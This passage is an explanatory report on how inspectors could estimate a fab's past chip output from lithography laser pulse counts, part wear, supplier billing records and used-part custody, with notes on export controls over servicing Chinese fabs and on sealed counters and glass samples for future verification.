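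A pulse total can still limit what a state can plausibly claim. To find the most wafers the fab could have made, the inspector would set s to 1 and use the lowest plausible values of p and k. Assuming that every wafer carried AI chips would then give an upper limit on AI chips. The inspector could also check a declaration for consistency. A state that declared 10,000 wafers would have trouble explaining enough pulses for 30,000, even with a 25 per cent error, unless test wafers or higher doses accounted for the difference. A state that declared all 30,000 would pass this check even if it falsely described AI chips as phone chips.

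The range would be narrower if one scanner had printed only a single layer that occurs once on each wafer, because k would then be exactly 1 for that scanner and the uncertain layer count would not matter. An inspector could measure p by watching the fab print a batch of production wafers and reading the pulse counter before and after, but only for current products and settings. For older products, a laboratory could cut open a chip and count its layers, though the cross-section might not show how many exposures each layer had needed.

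Comparing the number of EUV and DUV passes could help separate logic from memory. By Patel's figures, 3 nm logic needs about two and a half DUV passes for every EUV pass. Memory would probably have a higher ratio of DUV to EUV passes, since even SK hynix's newest DRAM has only about five EUV layers. The ratio would not distinguish an AI processor from a phone processor made with the same process.

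The steps after lithography are more useful for distinguishing AI chips from phone processors. TSMC packages Nvidia's H100 with stacks of high-bandwidth memory using a method called CoWoS, which IAPS describes as one of several advanced packaging techniques. Phone processors don't normally need high-bandwidth memory. The number of packages a CoWoS line had assembled would therefore be better evidence of AI chip production than a pulse count, though an inspector would also have to find the line and establish its past output.

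## Replacement, resets and falsification

A wear record is attractive because it might outlast the paperwork and should be harder to forge. Fetter made the same case for physical evidence from reactors. But graphite stays in a reactor for the reactor's whole life, while fabs regularly replace most of the parts that wear noticeably in a light source.

Whether the claim holds for lithography depends on three records that are easy to confuse. Wear is a change in the part itself, such as metal missing from an electrode. The pulse counter is a number in the laser's memory. The fitting record lists which part went into which machine, and when. Wear shows roughly how much use a part has had, but not when or in which machine, so an inspector needs the fitting record to interpret it.

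### Whether parts outlast paper

Written records often outlast consumable parts. In its *Form 10-K* for 2009, an annual report to US regulators, Cymer estimated that a laser in production would need up to four new discharge chambers a year, so hardly any chamber from that time can still be running with its original electrodes. In the same filing, which is still public, Cymer says its revenue from parts and service fell 21 per cent because chip makers fired fewer laser pulses. Someone studying that year's chip production would learn more from this filing than from any surviving chamber.

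A chamber that lasts a year and a half could easily outlast the detailed production data in the laser's memory. *Laser unit management system* (2019), a patent, describes a system that links each wafer to the laser pulses that exposed it. The memory can delete these data after a set period, which the fab apparently chooses.

Lens glass should outlast most records. ASML measures a machine's life in decades, and *Refurbished systems* reports that almost every lithography system the company has sold is still in use. Some of those machines have changed hands, however. *Revitalization through refurbishment* explains that ASML buys back older systems, reconditions them or their parts, and may sell them to another customer. The glass in a resold scanner would also show wear from the previous owner's exposures, so an inspector would need to know how much the scanner had been used before it arrived.

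### How a laser counts its pulses

*Maintenance strategy control system and monitoring method for gas discharge lasers* describes how a Cymer laser of the 1990s could count its pulses. One counter records the total fired. For each part with a limited life, the laser also counts the pulses since the part's last service and compares that number with a stored limit. The windows, for example, might need service after 500 million pulses, and a component of the power supply after 3 billion. The limits are stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, but this does not prevent someone from falsifying them.

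The pulse total may not start at zero, because the maker fires test pulses before shipping the laser. The laser lists its parts by type, such as "chamber" or "front window", so the count belongs to a position in the laser, and the operator needs a separate record to identify the individual chamber that was there. Newer lasers may store serial numbers electronically, but the 1990s design does not depend on them.

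If T₀ is the total at delivery, T the total now, and nᵢ the number of pulses fired while chamber i was in a given position, then

T − T₀ = n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ.

If the chamber records don't add up to the total, at least one entry is wrong. An operator could still invent a full set of records that adds up, but the inspector can independently check the entry for the current chamber against that chamber's wear.

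Suppose a laser's total pulse count was 300 Gp when a chamber was fitted and is now 340 Gp. The chamber's electrodes should show about 40 Gp of wear. If they show 70 Gp, and the measurement is accurate enough to rule out 40, somebody may have lowered the count or entered too late a fitting date. But the chamber may also have been partly worn when it was fitted, for innocent reasons. Enami, Fujimoto and Mizoguchi (2014), in *Laser apparatus*, describe moving a chamber from the position that tolerates less wear to another position in the same laser. Only the fitting record would distinguish such a move from a falsified count.

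Later designs spread the data over more equipment. In *Laser unit management system*, the scanner sends the laser a firing signal and the identities of the wafer and each scan. A server stores these identities with measurements of the pulses. The fab and the laser maker have separate access rights, and both can read a log that may include the total number of pulses. The system can also measure the laser's electricity use and cooling water flow. An operator who lowered the pulse total might therefore have to alter several other sets of data to match.

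The wafer data, if intact, could also help an inspector convert pulses to wafers. The laser fires some pulses between wafers to adjust itself. The inspector could use the data to separate these pulses from exposures and largely determine s, the share of pulses that exposed production wafers, but would still need to identify test wafers.

Fabs have collected laser data centrally for a long time. *Process monitoring system for lithography lasers* (Carlesi, Conway and colleagues, 2004) describes a server at each fab that communicates with every laser there. Gigaphoton offers to connect its laser monitoring to the fab's own fault-detection system. With more copies of the data, a falsified record is more likely to conflict with another copy, but one operator may control all the copies inside a fab. A copy held by a foreign supplier would be much harder for that operator to change.

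### Hiding production and exaggerating it

How hard falsification is depends on which way the state wants to mislead the inspector.

| Record | To hide production | To exaggerate production |
|---|---|---|
| Wear | Show a less worn part | Show a more worn part, or more worn parts |
| Pulse counter | Show a lower total | Show a higher total |
| Fitting record | Claim fewer replacements | Claim more replacements |

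A state that wants to hide production needs its parts to look less worn, and wear is mostly hard to undo. Electrodes do not regain lost metal, and enough heat to reverse the compaction of lens glass would probably ruin the lens. The main exception is the tin film on a collector, which hydrogen removes in normal operation. But the state could instead replace a worn part with a fresher one. Fabs replace parts routinely, and the newer collectors can be swapped in less than eight hours.

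The fresh part's wear is evidence only about the time since its installation, so it sets a minimum for the source's past pulses but no maximum. If a laser has fired 480 Gp in ten years and its current chamber has 60 Gp of wear, an inspector could reject a declaration of 30 Gp. But a declaration of 100 Gp would be consistent with the wear, even though it left out nearly four fifths of the pulses.

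A state might also want to exaggerate its past production, for example if an agreement based future quotas on past output, or if the state wanted to attribute AI chips from smuggling or a hidden fab to a declared fab. Its light sources would then need to show more wear than its real production had caused.

Adding wear is physically easier than removing it, because a laser wears whether or not its light reaches a wafer. If a state fired extra pulses to exaggerate its chip production, an inspector could not detect this from wear alone. However, those pulses would take up machine time and use up parts, and the fab would have no matching purchases of wafers and resist. A state that decided to exaggerate only after the event would also have to produce worn parts from years when its lasers had done less work. To detect exaggeration, an inspector should therefore give more weight to materials and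 finished chips than to the light source.

### Rebuilding the total from used parts

Replacing a part erases the record only if the old part disappears. If somebody keeps every used part, with its serial number and installation record, an inspector could add up the total wear.

At 4 Gp a month and 70 Gp per chamber, ten years of production would use about seven chambers in each position, or 14 in a two-chamber laser. If electrode wear gave each chamber's pulse count with an independent error of 30 per cent, the total for seven successive chambers would have an error of about 11 per cent. A calibration error shared by all the chambers would not average out.

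Each pulse passes through two chambers, so the pulse counts of all 14 chambers should add up to twice the laser's total, even if chambers have been moved between positions. The inspector would still need to know which positions each chamber had occupied to convert its wear into pulses, since the two chambers work at different energies.

A missing chamber is more serious, because losing one of the seven would lower the estimate by about a seventh, and the operator could say it had failed early and contributed little. An inspector could at least learn from the supplier's shipping list that the chamber had existed. Without an independent list, the inspector could not tell a full set from one with chambers removed.

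Used parts usually go back to the supplier. According to Cymer's 2009 filing, a customer paid less for a new part if it returned the old one. Most of these exchanges involved discharge chambers, and Cymer reused some of their metal in new assemblies. Cymer's *Form 10-K* for 2012 describes the same arrangement, including a plant in South Korea that refurbished chambers from Korea and the rest of the Asia-Pacific region. Chambers sent there from other countries may also have left customs records.

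Returned parts leave the operator's control, but they don't survive as evidence for long. ASML re-used 87 per cent of the parts returned by customers and its own factories in 2022 and aimed for 95 per cent by 2025 (Middleton, 2023, *Seven ways that ASML is making re-use an everyday mantra*). Gigaphoton also recycles chambers. Searches found no published figure for how long a used chamber waits before being taken apart, but suppliers have a commercial reason to keep the wait short, since stored parts tie up material they could use.

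The cost of keeping the parts would probably not be prohibitive. Cymer valued the reusable material in the modules it received in 2009 at $14.9 million, less than 5 per cent of its revenue. An agreement could avoid most of that cost by letting inspectors measure the electrodes before refurbishment and keep only those, while the supplier reused the rest of the chamber. This custody scheme is an inference from how the suppliers handle parts, and neither Cymer nor ASML describes it.

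### Contracts that charge by the pulse

Cymer has also had a financial reason to count pulses accurately. It introduced a service contract called OnPulse in 2007, and in the 2009 filing it promised customers running costs that "scale directly with pulse utilization". The contract covered replacement parts and support, and the cost per pulse fell each year. Cymer therefore almost certainly charged by the pulse, although the exact terms may have varied between customers.

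A fab would pay less under such a contract if it reported fewer pulses, so Cymer had reason to check the fab's count. Cymer's service included on-site engineers and continuous monitoring of the laser. Laser Focus World's *Cymer's OnPulse laserlife program covers 900 installed lithography light sources* also mentions round-the-clock remote monitoring. The invoices would give an inspector a second record of the pulse total, made by a company that would lose money from an undercount. If the fab later lowered its own counter, it would have to explain why it had paid for more pulses than the counter showed.

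The contracts became a large part of Cymer's business. Revenue from contracts and service agreements rose from $48.8 million in 2007 to $325 million in 2012, when sales and refurbishment of replacement parts brought in only $46.6 million. Not all of the $325 million came from OnPulse, and lasers outside the programme would have no such invoices. The programme was still running in 2017, when Cymer offered its 40 Gp service package only to OnPulse customers. ASML already owned Cymer by then, so it probably has the older records, if anyone has kept them.

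These invoices are documents, so they don't support the claim that hardware is better evidence than documents. They are strong evidence because the state doesn't control them. For DUV lasers under such contracts, a foreign supplier's billing data could well give a more accurate total than any measurement of electrodes. Wear would then be used to check that nobody had tampered with the counter on which the bill was based.

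### China and the limits on servicing

The evidence from suppliers is much weaker if a state services its own machines, and China may soon have to. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese fabs have 340 or more DUV machines, up from less than half that at the end of 2023. SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, uses some of its machines to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950.

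More than half of these machines have therefore been in China for less than three years. At 4 Gp a month, a laser would fire at most 144 Gp in that time, or about two chamber lifetimes. If the machines were new when they arrived, many of their lasers would still be on their first, second or third set of chambers. For now, a few used parts could cover nearly the whole history of these lasers, if someone had kept them.

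Export rules could soon cut these machines off from their suppliers. The MATCH Act, a US bill introduced in April 2026, would press allies to match American controls on chip-making equipment. A draft from March, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), asks allied governments to require licences for servicing at certain Chinese facilities and to deny those licences as a matter of policy. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), who is a sponsor of the Senate version, also lists limits on servicing and technical support. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, a committee has since removed a blanket ban on one type of etching tool, but the bill would still name five Chinese firms. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the servicing clause critical.

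Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that the Senate version of the bill covers repairs and software updates. It would allow 150 days for diplomacy, extendable by up to 90, before the US Commerce Department had to restrict certain foreign equipment itself. The Netherlands has lobbied against the bill, which would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). As of early December 2026, Congress had not decided whether to attach the measure to the annual defence bill.

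If the bill passed and the Dutch complied, ASML's engineers would no longer visit the fabs covered by the bill. Used parts would probably stop going back to the supplier, and remote monitoring might stop too. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted in Hindustan Times, expects that the machines would pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make lithography equipment. The company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. The ban is meant to slow China's production of advanced chips, but it would also make that production harder to verify later. Its supporters might reasonably accept this drawback, since there is not yet any agreement that would require the evidence.

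Some evidence would remain. The glass in ASML's scanners would stay in place, and the lens maker might still have its factory measurements. The supplier's last reading of each pulse counter would also remain outside China, so inspectors would have to account only for the pulses fired since that reading.

A state that makes its own light sources has more control over the evidence. It could make as many replacement chambers as it wanted, and inspectors would have no foreign shipping list to check for missing ones. They would also depend on the state for the electrodes' original dimensions and wear rate. In China, local suppliers' share of chip-making tool sales rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate by the broker Bernstein cited in Hindustan Times. That figure covers all kinds of tools, so it does not show how many Chinese fabs use domestic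 lasers.

The difficulty is greatest for EUV. The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, so an EUV source there would most likely be a domestic design. Published wear rates for ASML's collectors would not apply to it, and even those rates differ by more than a factor of ten between generations of ASML's sources.

Inspectors could calibrate the wear measurements themselves by running a domestic source for several months and measuring its parts before and after. This would require the state's cooperation and would apply only to the version they tested. China might also refuse to send used parts abroad. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes supply-chain rules from April 2026 that combine China's export controls and anti-sanctions measures. Such rules might provide a legal basis for refusing.

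### Preparing before an agreement

Measuring old parts is the only physical way to learn about past years. For future years, inspectors could install equipment designed to keep a record. Baker notes that in nuclear arms control, all the strongest verification systems followed weaker ones. He recommends developing affordable inspection methods that protect secrets, and starting with an incomplete system that states can extend when they have the political will.

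Baker suggests putting instruments on chip-making machines. Baker and colleagues propose sensors and tamper-proof enclosures for data centres, with both sides checking the devices. They caution that many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Using sealed counters, tagged parts and glass samples in lithography light sources, as described below, is an inference from these proposals and from the evidence on wear.

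A sealed counter would count every pulse with its own light sensor in the beam, and would need a tamper-evident case and a memory that the operator could not rewrite. A ten-year total of 480 billion pulses fits into 39 binary digits, so the counter could report output without revealing anything about masks or designs. It would count only the pulses of the source it was attached to, so inspectors would also have to check that the fab had not brought in another source. Comparing the sealed counter with the laser's own counter would show whether the laser's counter could be trusted.

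Tags would help keep a full set of used parts. An inspector would mark each part before installation and check the mark at removal. The tag would have to be on the piece that wears, because a refurbished chamber can have new electrodes in an old vessel. For domestic lasers, which have no foreign shipping list, tags would also serve as a substitute from the day the scheme began.

Operators of nuclear power reactors place surveillance capsules containing samples of the vessel's steel inside the reactor and remove them at intervals to test how radiation has changed the metal. Inspectors could similarly put small pieces of fused silica glass in a weak side beam from the laser and keep matching pieces from the same block as a baseline. The glass would sit ahead of the mask, so the chip pattern would not affect its dose, and inspectors could measure it without opening the lens.

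An inspector would want glass that changes strongly and predictably, while a lens designer wants glass that changes as little as possible. Glass B in the Canon tests comes close to what an inspector would want. Its refractive index rose in direct proportion to NI²/τ, where N is the number of pulses, I the fluence per pulse and τ the pulse length. If I and τ were known, a 5 per cent error in the measured change would therefore cause only a 5 per cent error in N.

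A second glass could remove the need to know I. In glass A, rarefaction depends on NI, while compaction depends on NI²/τ, as in glass B. The inspector could use glass B to find NI²/τ, calculate the compaction in glass A, and subtract it to find NI. The number of pulses would then be

N = (NI)² / (τ × NI²/τ).

As an example, take 40 Gp at 0.2 mJ/cm² per pulse and a pulse length of 30 ns. The Canon coefficients predict a rise of about 407 parts per billion (ppb) in glass B and a fall of about 859 ppb in glass A. Working backwards, the rise in glass B gives NI²/τ = 53.3, with N in millions. This corresponds to about 597 ppb of compaction in glass A, so rarefaction must have lowered its index by 1,456 ppb. Dividing by 0.182 gives NI = 8,000, and then

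N = 8,000² / (30 × 53.3) ≈ 40,000 million pulses,

which is the 40 Gp assumed at the start.

If the pulse energy had varied, this method would give too low a number, though often only slightly. For a laser that fired half its pulses at 10 millijoules and half at 15, the result would be about 4 per cent low. Variation in energy would never make the result too high, so an inspector could still use it as a minimum when checking for hidden production. Errors in measuring NI matter more. The formula squares NI, so an error of 5 per cent in it would become an error of about 10 per cent in N.

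Inspectors could stay within the 40 Gp range of the Canon tests by changing the samples about every ten months. They would also need to seal the holder, because an operator could otherwise lower the reading by shielding or exchanging the glass. A forger would then have to defeat both the sealed counter and the glass, which work on different principles.

Hydrogen would clean a sample mirror near the plasma in an EUV source, just as it cleans the collector, so a sealed counter would be better. It would have to count flashes of EUV light rather than laser pulses, because the drive laser fires two or three times at each droplet.
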